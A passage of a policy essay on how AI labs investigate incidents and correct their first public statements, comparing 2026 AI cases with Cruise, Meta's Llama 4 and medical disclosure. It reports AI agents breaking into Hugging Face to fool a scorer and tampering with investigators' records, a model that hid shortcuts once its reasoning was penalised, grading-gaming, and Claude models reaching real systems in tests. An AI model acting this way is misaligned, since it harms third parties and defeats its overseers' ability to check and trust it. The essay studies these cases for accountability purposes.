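The committee agrees on its rules before it sees any results. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, as they did for the imaginary coding assistant. Committees therefore often require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early for benefit, such as a p-value below 0.001, and may accept weaker evidence to stop one for harm.

An AI lab could give its raw test results to a committee like those that monitor drug trials before the team writing the system card interprets them, and let the committee recommend delaying a release. This would work best for planned tests, since a drug trial has a comparison group and a main question chosen in advance. If an agent did something nobody had imagined, no existing rule would cover it. The committee would also be too slow for an emergency, and such committees usually decide whether a trial should continue rather than investigate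 what went wrong.

### Five possible investigators

To find the cause, a lab can choose among people with very different strengths. The table gives rough generalisations:

| Investigator | Speed | Access | Knowledge | Remaining ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original team | Hours | Everything it already uses | Knows the system best | Built the system or made the claim |
| Another internal team | Days | Most records, if managers insist | Knows the company's tools, but not every detail | Same employer and colleagues |
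| A paid outsider | Days or weeks | Whatever the contract allows | Often expert in the method, but new to the system | The fee, and hope of further work |
| An unpaid outsider | Weeks | Whatever the lab offers | Often expert in AI behaviour, but new to the system | Needs the lab's goodwill to be invited again |
| A public body with legal powers | Weeks for urgent advice, a year or so for a full report | Whatever the law lets it demand | Depends on the specialists it can hire | Politics, budgets and staff with industry connections |

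The original team has to act first, because only its members can quickly contain the problem and save the evidence. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI says the agents had created 22 administrator accounts, which its responders removed within hours of connecting them to a test. But the same people don't also have to decide what caused the incident or write the public account.

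OpenAI also used both kinds of outsiders. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings while working for OpenAI's lawyers. That arrangement can give an expert excellent access, but the client normally controls what the public learns. For a separate study of how its models had behaved, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which charged no fee.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned only two days, at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data.

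Those extra visits gave the researchers a more complete set of transcripts. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents whose activity explained how the attack began. On the last visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search, for any agent that had used the main message board. METR then chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. It concluded that agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Outside investigators who can't search a company's systems themselves can use this kind of check to test whether the company has given them a fair sample.

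OpenAI made the final decision on what the investigation covered. It said it started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the relevant software that day, and ended it on 13 July because that was the date of the last serious attack by a model on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not ask METR to confirm that no model had gained such access earlier. Nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July onwards.

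These dates are reasonable for a study of the attack itself, but they left out the first signs of trouble in May and the days after 13 July, when agents broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore say a lot about the agents, but very little about whether OpenAI had interpreted the earlier warnings fairly. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* noted that what happened after the agents took over part of OpenAI's systems remained largely unexplained.

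METR had recently called for a more thorough investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted outsiders to be able to run every model involved and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the researchers could not run the main model, which the company had already deactivated, and their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

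The researchers' lack of inside knowledge caused some mistakes. They thought one label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR found that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. An investigator who accepts a company's tools may need to check some conclusions with another company's model.

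### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, on 21 July, that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions" for an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers before the attack. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

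Hiding the answers better might have fixed the problem if the agents had only been trying to get them. But an agent trying to fool the scorer also has a reason to interfere with the records investigators rely on, and METR found that some agents had tried to.

The correction doesn't show that OpenAI had favoured a reassuring explanation. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and the motive it proposed, cheating to get the answers, was unflattering. That explanation was also partly right, since Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' less common reasons for joining the attack.

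It is also unclear how much the outsiders' independence contributed. They had more time and more complete data than OpenAI had on 21 July, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, whose own investigation was still under way. Those researchers might have reached the same conclusion on their own. Finding out would require a dated record of what they believed about the motive before METR arrived.

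### Who could change or block the report

METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis. The credits funded work that OpenAI wanted done, and they probably gave METR less reason to please OpenAI than its need for future invitations did. METR acknowledged in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

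This admission is unusually candid, but it is hard to know what to do with it because METR doesn't say which judgments changed or in which direction. An investigator could keep a private list of such judgments and have a second outsider, who doesn't need the lab's goodwill, review them before publication.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited quotations from the models' chain of thought to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. It also gave feedback that led METR to correct errors and edit the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR was free to say whether the redactions mattered, and it stated on the first page that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

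Anthropic had a broader power, a veto, over METR's review of its February 2026 risk report. METR reports that Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing, despite the review's criticisms. METR was also free throughout to tell people that it was conducting the review, so it would have looked bad if the review had suddenly disappeared.

OpenAI's power to redact was formally narrower than a veto, but almost everything METR learned at OpenAI was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed most of the report. A veto can also influence what a reviewer writes even if it is never used. Because METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, we can't tell from this case how Anthropic would have treated a review that rejected it. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

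The same veto applied to METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model might sabotage the company's work. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what the criticism changed. If it had published only the second review, Anthropic's original report would have looked better than it was.

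METR had better terms in its pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence the report included, but METR says they "had no editorial control".

All these arrangements depended on an invitation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the company's next major risk report, in August 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

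### The case for a public investigator

Arnold and Llerena, two advocates of a public investigator, object to this dependence. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a US federal body, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that can demand documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

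The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* explains that Congress requires the agency to investigate every civil aviation accident in the US, so an airline can't avoid an investigation by not asking for one. An equivalent agency for AI could have set its own dates for the Hugging Face investigation and asked what OpenAI's managers knew in May. State attorneys general can already demand some of this evidence, but their job is to enforce the law, and a company can make a serious mistake without breaking it.

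Public investigators can publish findings before their final report. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board issued urgent recommendations in March and finished its investigation about a year after the crash. An AI lab may release several models in a year, so early findings would matter even more.

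The NTSB can't make anyone follow its advice. NTSB (2026) reports that the collision led to 50 safety recommendations, and in March 2026 Congress was still considering a bill that would require government departments to act. But an investigator that doesn't write or enforce the rules has less reason to defend them. An AI regulator that had approved a lab's safeguards would have its own public claim to protect after an accident.

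One objection is that AI incidents are much harder to define than plane crashes. METR's pilot study documented 44 cases in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, and many such cases cause little or no harm. An investigating body would never finish if it examined them all thoroughly, but it would miss early warnings if it waited for serious harm. It would need a threshold for opening an investigation, and companies would have a reason to describe their incidents as falling just below it.

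Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes compulsory disclosure, warns in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that such rules can backfire by producing information of little use, and that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. He would prefer to concentrate on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a policy group, replies that a well-designed reporting system reduces the legal risk. They were discussing an incident database, but companies would fear lawsuits at least as much if investigators could demand internal messages, and staff might respond by writing less down.

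US law gives aviation investigations partial protection by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of civil suits for damages. Lawyers can still use much of the underlying evidence, so the rule protects the investigators' conclusions more than the company's records. An AI law could copy the rule and also punish companies for destroying records after an incident.

Expertise would be harder to secure by law. The NTSB relies on technical help from manufacturers and airlines, whose employees take part in its investigations under its direction. A similar body for AI would depend on the labs even more, since few people outside them have worked with the largest models. It would probably still need the original team to explain the system, but the investigators would choose the questions.

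A lab can adopt part of this without waiting for a law. OpenAI and METR agreed their terms eight days after OpenAI had told the public about the intrusion, when both already knew roughly what the investigation might find. A lab could instead sign an agreement before anything goes wrong, as a drug company does with a monitoring committee. The agreement could let the investigator extend the dates, report any refusal to provide data, and publish without the lab's approval, with only those redactions that a second outsider accepts as necessary. A lab that refused these terms beforehand would be unlikely to offer them after an embarrassing incident.

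## Making the first statement and correcting it

Even a lab that has an agreement with outside investigators usually has to tell the public something before they finish. This first statement is a new public claim. If it names a cause, the people still looking for the cause have a company position to confirm or contradict, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that this could make them less open-minded.

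Once a lab has publicly named a cause, later evidence for a different one has to be stronger to persuade it. Accepting a log that points to another cause would mean admitting a mistake and telling the journalists who repeated it, which the lab wouldn't have to do if it had said nothing about the cause. Silence is still not a good alternative, because users may need information to protect themselves and other people may get the story wrong.

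### What a first statement needs

A lab can say something useful without committing itself to an explanation. The statement should separate what staff observed from what they infer, and admit what they don't know. It should also give the date of the next update and name the earlier claims under review. The developer of the imaginary coding assistant might write:

> On 3 March, version 4 of our assistant deleted a file in a user's "contracts" folder while tidying "invoices". We have a recording of the session. We suspect that a shortcut made the two folders look like one, but we have not tested this. We don't know whether other users have lost files. For now, we have blocked the assistant from deleting anything outside its assigned folder. We are reviewing our claim that the assistant deletes files outside that folder in fewer than about 1% of such tasks. We will publish an update by 10 March,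 even if we have learned nothing more.

The unknowns are the hardest part to publish, because reporters learn from them what to ask next. But publishing them makes later corrections easier. A developer that has admitted it doesn't know whether other users lost files can report forty more deletions without contradicting itself. If the developer also names the claim under review, it can't treat the incident as unrelated to what it has advertised. It can review the claim without withdrawing it, since one deletion is compatible with a rate below 1%.

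A company can follow this form and still say very little. "We are investigating reports of unexpected behaviour" contains no false inference, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to keep using the product. The more common mistake is probably to state an inference as though it were an observation. An outsider can check for this by asking how the company could have known each statement at the time.

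### What Cruise told the press

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The taxi ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Its software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision, so the taxi then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

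Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told people afterwards. Its lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) released the firm's report that January and filed it with a California regulator.

The first news stories blamed Cruise's vehicle and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed otherwise, and its leaders set out to correct the story. Soon after midnight, communications staff drafted a talking point for reporters saying that the vehicle "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know about the dragging, and they were guessing about what the vehicle had done next because the video did not show it pulling over.

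Someone could defend the sentence as literally true, since the vehicle did stop for an instant. But any reader would have understood that it stayed where it was. Within hours, many people at Cruise knew that it hadn't:

| Time on 3 October | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m. | Staff draft the "complete stop" sentence |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video becomes available, but the system alerts nobody |
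| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts data suggesting that the vehicle moved with the woman underneath, in a chat channel with 77 members |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a meeting that discusses the movement |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide to leave the published statement alone |
| Into the afternoon | Staff keep giving reporters the "complete stop" sentence |

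Cruise could have known even sooner. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the vehicle finally stopped. The contractor's photographs were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened that database from 5:11 a.m. on, but the system does not record who looked at the pictures.

Using the form described above, Cruise could have corrected the false story just as quickly by saying that its video showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, that it did not yet know what its own vehicle had done after the impact, and that it would say more by 9 a.m. The update would still have been bad news, but Cruise would not have had to retract its first statement.

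### Why Cruise kept the statement

At the 6:45 a.m. meeting, Cruise's leaders considered whether to change the statement. One person told Quinn Emanuel that they kept it because "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". The leaders apparently treated having already made the statement publicly as a reason not to correct it. This account is more direct evidence of commitment pressure than anything in the Therac-25 or Vioxx records.

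It is still one person's recollection, and messages from the time show other motives. The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories, and later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Another employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner", which sounds like concealment. Cruise also wanted to expand in San Francisco, so it would have had a commercial reason to keep quiet even if it had said nothing before.

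The pressure mainly affected what Cruise reported, since its leaders had learned what the vehicle did. It may also have affected how they judged the event. When engineers asked whether to take the vehicles off the road until they had a fix, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. A month later, Cruise recalled the driving systems in all 950 of its vehicles. But Vogt's view also rested on the fleet's overall driving record, and a chief executive who had made no public statement might have said the same.

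Cruise's leaders were in a difficult position because their main message was true. The Nissan had caused the accident, and the early stories were unfair to Cruise. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the leaders became "fixated" on correcting those stories. People who have just found others' errors may find it particularly hard to notice their own.

On 5 October a Forbes reporter who had heard about the dragging asked Cruise for comment. Cruise decided not to respond, and Forbes published the story the next day. On 13 October, when an employee was about to send the old talking points to another reporter, a company lawyer objected to the "complete stop" sentence: "I don't think we can say this." Cruise deleted the sentence from its plan but did not tell the outlets that had already printed it.

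Cruise publicly described the vehicle's movement on 24 October, the day California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permit. Cruise wrote that the vehicle had attempted to pull over, "pulling the individual forward approximately 20 feet". It did not say plainly that its vehicle had "dragged the individual" until a later post, when it released Quinn Emanuel's findings.

### What Cruise showed regulators

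Cruise's staff planned to be more open with regulators than with reporters. They would play the full video and answer questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself". Notes of their discussion before the first federal meeting, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described the vehicle's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly".

The video kept freezing. According to at least two people, the engineer playing it also stopped it after the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterwards a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out before the vehicle moved again.

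Accounts still differ on which video Cruise played at the DMV meeting an hour later. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered which one they played said it was the full video, but the DMV said the footage ended when the vehicle first stopped. A check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive, though Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably at least tried to play the full version. Both sides agree that nobody explained the dragging aloud.

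That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. They noticed the second movement, asked to see it again and got direct answers. Two of the four Cruise employees in the room had never seen the full video before, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". The DMV learned of the movement from another agency.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, filed the day after the accident, left out the dragging, although the form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal mainly responsible for these reports said he did not know about the dragging at the time. When the ten-day update was due, he asked colleagues in one message whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the woman. A colleague answered "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this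 as an answer to both questions, checked the incident database, and reported that there were no updates.

The company therefore has to set a deadline for the next update and also have someone compare its previous statement, sentence by sentence, with what it now knows. A list of unknowns would have helped here, because "what did the vehicle do after the impact?" is much less likely to get an accidentally incomplete answer than "any updates?"

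### Penalties and blame

In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, dated September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because of its first two reports. Its third, filed on 3 November 2023, was the first under the agency's crash-reporting order to describe the dragging. Cruise added the description at GM's urging, a day after describing the movement in a separate recall report to the agency. The California Public Utilities Commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Carrier Management (2024). Cruise had earlier offered $75,000.

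In November 2024 Cruise also accepted a criminal charge over its first report and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors will drop the charge if Cruise meets certain conditions for three years.

These sums were small for a company of Cruise's size. It lost much more when the DMV suspended its driverless permit and Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. By January 2024 eleven employees involved in the briefings had left, and Cruise had cut its staff by 24%. All three financial penalties concerned what it had told regulators, and no authority appears to have fined it for telling reporters that the vehicle stopped at once.

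Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. It found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. It gave the good reason that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which would have been odd if Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from that agency. But the lawyers also heard that one employee had left the DMV meeting saying something like "we dodged a bullet".

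The criminal settlement is hard to reconcile with that finding. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes the offence as providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", and Cruise accepted responsibility for that charge. A company may admit more than it believes to avoid a trial, and it can intend to influence an investigation without intending to deceive. Still, the admission makes it difficult to treat the affair purely as bad coordination.

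Quinn Emanuel's clients also limited what it could establish. The firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that GM was also a client, and that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's. Even so, the lawyers published messages that badly embarrassed their clients, and few AI incidents have such a detailed record.

### Meta's reply about Llama 4

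Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, had done very well on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Users soon complained that the released models were worse than expected, and some accused Meta of training them on benchmark questions.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, responded in a post reproduced in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He denied the accusation about test questions, writing, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality to early implementations that various companies had set up in a hurry, and expected them to take several days to stabilize.

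Parts of this reply were sensible. Al-Dahle described the cause as "our best understanding", which marked it as an inference, and new models often do run badly at first on other companies' servers. His explanation could also be tested, since the complaints should have faded as the bugs were fixed.

But bugs could not explain why Maverick had looked so much better on LMArena, because that was a different model. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, who compared its answers with the released model's and said "They aren't close." Meta's launch announcement had attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", but LMArena's operators thought this disclosure was inadequate. They wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

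Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a Financial Times interview as he was leaving the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him more fully, including his statement that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

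LeCun did not contradict Al-Dahle's denial. Al-Dahle had firmly denied the more serious accusation, that Meta trained a model on the test questions, and had offered an innocent cause for the complaints. He had not addressed the practice LeCun later described, choosing a different model for each test, which may be all that Meta did. LeCun was leaving to start his own company, and he worked in a separate research group, so he may have known about the tests second-hand. But his account fits what LMArena had already said.

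The case is weak evidence of commitment pressure. If LeCun is right, people at Meta knew how the company had obtained its scores before it published them, so they had no unexpected result to misread. The case does suggest that outsiders can check a company's explanation by listing each complaint separately and seeing which ones the explanation would account for.

### Google's accidental penalty

A company can also publish an embarrassing result that helps its case. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's chain of thought too. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

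This finding is useful because anyone who looked only at the first number would have thought the penalty was working. Google presented it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Because the result supports that policy, its publication is weak evidence of how Google treats results that contradict its claims. A company that publishes only what suits it would also have published this result. The disclosure was somewhat unfavorable to Google, which had to admit that it had broken its own rule by mistake. In the same account, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training.

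A harder test would be a run in which the same accident made a model disclose its shortcuts more often. Google would then have had a reason to suspect an artefact, and outsiders could have learned something from whether it published the result, how long it took to do so and how many extra checks it ran first.

### Does admitting an error ruin people?

Cruise's leaders feared that a correction would cost them credibility. Research on scientists suggests that people in their position may overestimate this cost.

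Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, studied how retracting a paper affects citations to the same scientists' earlier papers. Each earlier paper lost an average of 6.9% of its citations per year compared with similar papers by other people. There was no such loss when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

This doesn't prove that reporting their own errors protected them. Their errors may have been more innocent, or they may already have had a better reputation for honesty. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found that eminent scientists suffered more than others after retractions for misconduct, but found no such difference after honest mistakes. A well-known lab may likewise have much more to fear from looking dishonest than from looking wrong.

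For *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists about hypothetical findings that other researchers had failed to replicate. The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt their reputations among colleagues. They also thought better of a researcher who admitted having been wrong than of one who didn't. However, they were judging imaginary people, and would probably be less forgiving of a real competitor for a job.

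The findings seem to conflict with Dorison's experiments, in which observers trusted an executive more for finishing a doomed product than for abandoning it. This may be because the executive had made a decision that others could see as a promise, while the scientists had made a factual claim. If so, a lab should find it easier to correct a claim like "our agents broke in to get the answers" than to abandon a product it had promised to customers.

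The University of Michigan's hospitals provide evidence involving real money. In the early 2000s they began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation when their own review found that the care had been poor. When they thought the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended it. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the periods before and after in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*:

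| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits or stays, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The hospitals' average liability costs also fell by about 59%, so admitting errors clearly did not ruin them. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, which had no comparison group, so the programme may have caused only part of the drop. The hospitals also employed their doctors and insured themselves, which let one organisation decide to apologise and pay.

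An AI lab is in a very different position from a hospital or a scientist. A hospital usually speaks privately to one patient, who already knows that something went wrong. A lab speaks to customers, investors, rivals and regulators at once, and may be telling them about something they would never have discovered. A scientist who retracts a paper loses the paper, whereas a lab that withdraws a safety claim may have to delay a product. The studies give reason to doubt that admitting an error is always ruinous, but a lab can't use them to predict the consequences of its own correction.

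Cruise's losses don't settle this either. The DMV suspended its permit both because Cruise failed to disclose the dragging and because a vehicle that moved with a person beneath it was dangerous. The second reason would have remained even if Cruise had announced everything at 7 a.m. Prompt disclosure would probably have spared Cruise the fines and much of the anger, but perhaps not the loss of its permit.

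### Duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53 requires the developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

Most surprising results are not critical safety incidents under the law. Gomez and colleagues found only one category that doesn't require harm to have occurred: a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and deception in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. They also note that a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm could fall below the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

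SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't require it to. The rules that applied to Cruise were stricter. Under the order described by NHTSA, a company must file an update on the tenth day and, whenever it receives important new information, another by the middle of the following month. Cruise broke those rules, but they allowed NHTSA to penalise it for leaving its first account uncorrected.

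Nolan mentions that the Californian law also bans misleading statements about a company's compliance, which is relevant to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The ban extends to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The ban would not cover Meta's reply about Llama 4, because the quality of a chatbot's answers is not a catastrophic risk, though ordinary consumer or securities law might apply.

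The law makes an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is sensible, because first statements are often wrong. But the law doesn't expressly require the company to correct such a statement when it learns that it was wrong. If the company then repeated the claim, it would be making a new statement and could no longer say it was reasonable. It is less clear whether the exception would still protect a company that left the old claim on its website.

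The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths; serious damage to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers can apply the last category in practice, because developers would first have to work out which laws count and what a breach would look like in their own data.

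A voluntary official code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, sets a timetable for this duty. Signatories send a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, then an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This is close to the form described earlier, because the first report is provisional.

In California and the EU, companies send these reports to officials, who keep most of the details confidential. A lab could therefore meet all its reporting duties while the public continued to believe its first statement.

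### Whether liability encourages correction

The effect of a penalty depends on what triggers it. Suppose that correcting a mistaken statement would cost a company 2 units in lost sales and embarrassment, while staying silent would cost it 8 if somebody found out and nothing if nobody did. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 2/8, or 25%. Now add a fine of 4 units:

| What the company pays the fine for | Cost of correcting | Cost if others find out | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
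|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| The original mistake, however it comes to light | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Failing to correct the mistake | 2 | 12 | 17% |

A fine for making a mistake gives a company more reason to stay silent about it, while a fine for failing to correct the mistake gives it less. This is true even though the company also pays the first kind of fine if others expose the mistake. Fines that grow each day, like the one California's utilities regulator imposed on Cruise, penalize the failure to correct. SB 53's good-faith exception also makes silence less attractive, because it protects honest mistakes.

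Even without a fine, Cruise was unlikely to benefit from staying silent about the dragging on the morning of 3 October. More than 100 people knew about it. If each had only a 2% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so was about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Cruise was also about to offer the video to several government agencies. Its leaders had not slept much that night and may not have made any such calculation. If they didn't, larger fines might have changed little.

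Lawyers sometimes advise companies to say nothing because an admission could help someone sue them. Many US states try to reduce this risk for doctors by barring their apologies as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested these laws with a large insurer's records in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*. The laws made little difference for surgeons. For doctors who don't regularly perform surgery, they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment, probably because patients learn from an apology about an error they hadn't known of and can then look for other evidence. Michigan's hospitals had offered compensation as well as an apology, which may be why lawsuits against them fell.

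Liability eventually made Cruise more open. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says it gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and sharing privileged documents. But Cruise offered to cooperate after learning that the government was investigating. Before that, the clearest effect of legal caution was the lawyer's objection on 13 October, which stopped staff from repeating a false sentence but did not lead anyone to correct it.

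A lab can make correction more routine than it was at Cruise. It can keep a list of everyone who received the first statement and send them each correction. It can also leave the original wording visible, with the dates when staff learned it was wrong and when the company said so. At Cruise, those dates were three weeks apart. An outsider who collects such dates over several incidents can see whether a lab corrects itself before a reporter or regulator asks, and whether it takes longer when the correction is unwelcome. OpenAI called its first account of the Hugging Face attack preliminary, which made the stated motive easier to revise. Anthropic later had to revise its own July 2026 statement about security incidents.

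## How Anthropic revised its first account of its 2026 security incidents

Anthropic published three accounts of the same security incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026, and in the third it withdrew part of the first. It also published much of the evidence behind the change, so outsiders can judge how well it supports each version.

### What Anthropic had said earlier

On 7 April 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, whose clients may be in more danger than a novice's because the expert takes them on harder climbs. A more capable model may fail less often, but people give it harder jobs and watch it less closely,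 so each failure can do more damage.

Anthropic supported the warning with examples from internal use, where its staff had seen a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In the worst ones, the model had taken reckless shortcuts to finish a task, and in rare cases it seemed to hide what it had done. Anthropic admitted that its automated tests had not revealed how serious this could be, because they did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary that month from the Institute for Security and Technology, singles out the pairing of "best-aligned" with "greatest risk" as one of the most important statements in the card.

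Anthropic's explanation predicts that failures will be rare and severe, so a model that often behaved recklessly would contradict it. This pair of claims can therefore be contradicted, even though good behaviour supports one half and bad behaviour the other.

The incidents that Anthropic later disclosed involved other models, including Claude Mythos 5, which had its own system card in June, so they could not strictly disprove a claim about Mythos Preview. They would mainly have surprised someone who had concluded from the April card that each new Claude model would behave better than the last.

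### The July account

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and made the incidents public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

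During hacking exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests supplied by the security company Irregular left them connected. The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model.

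Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. It also noted that the newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

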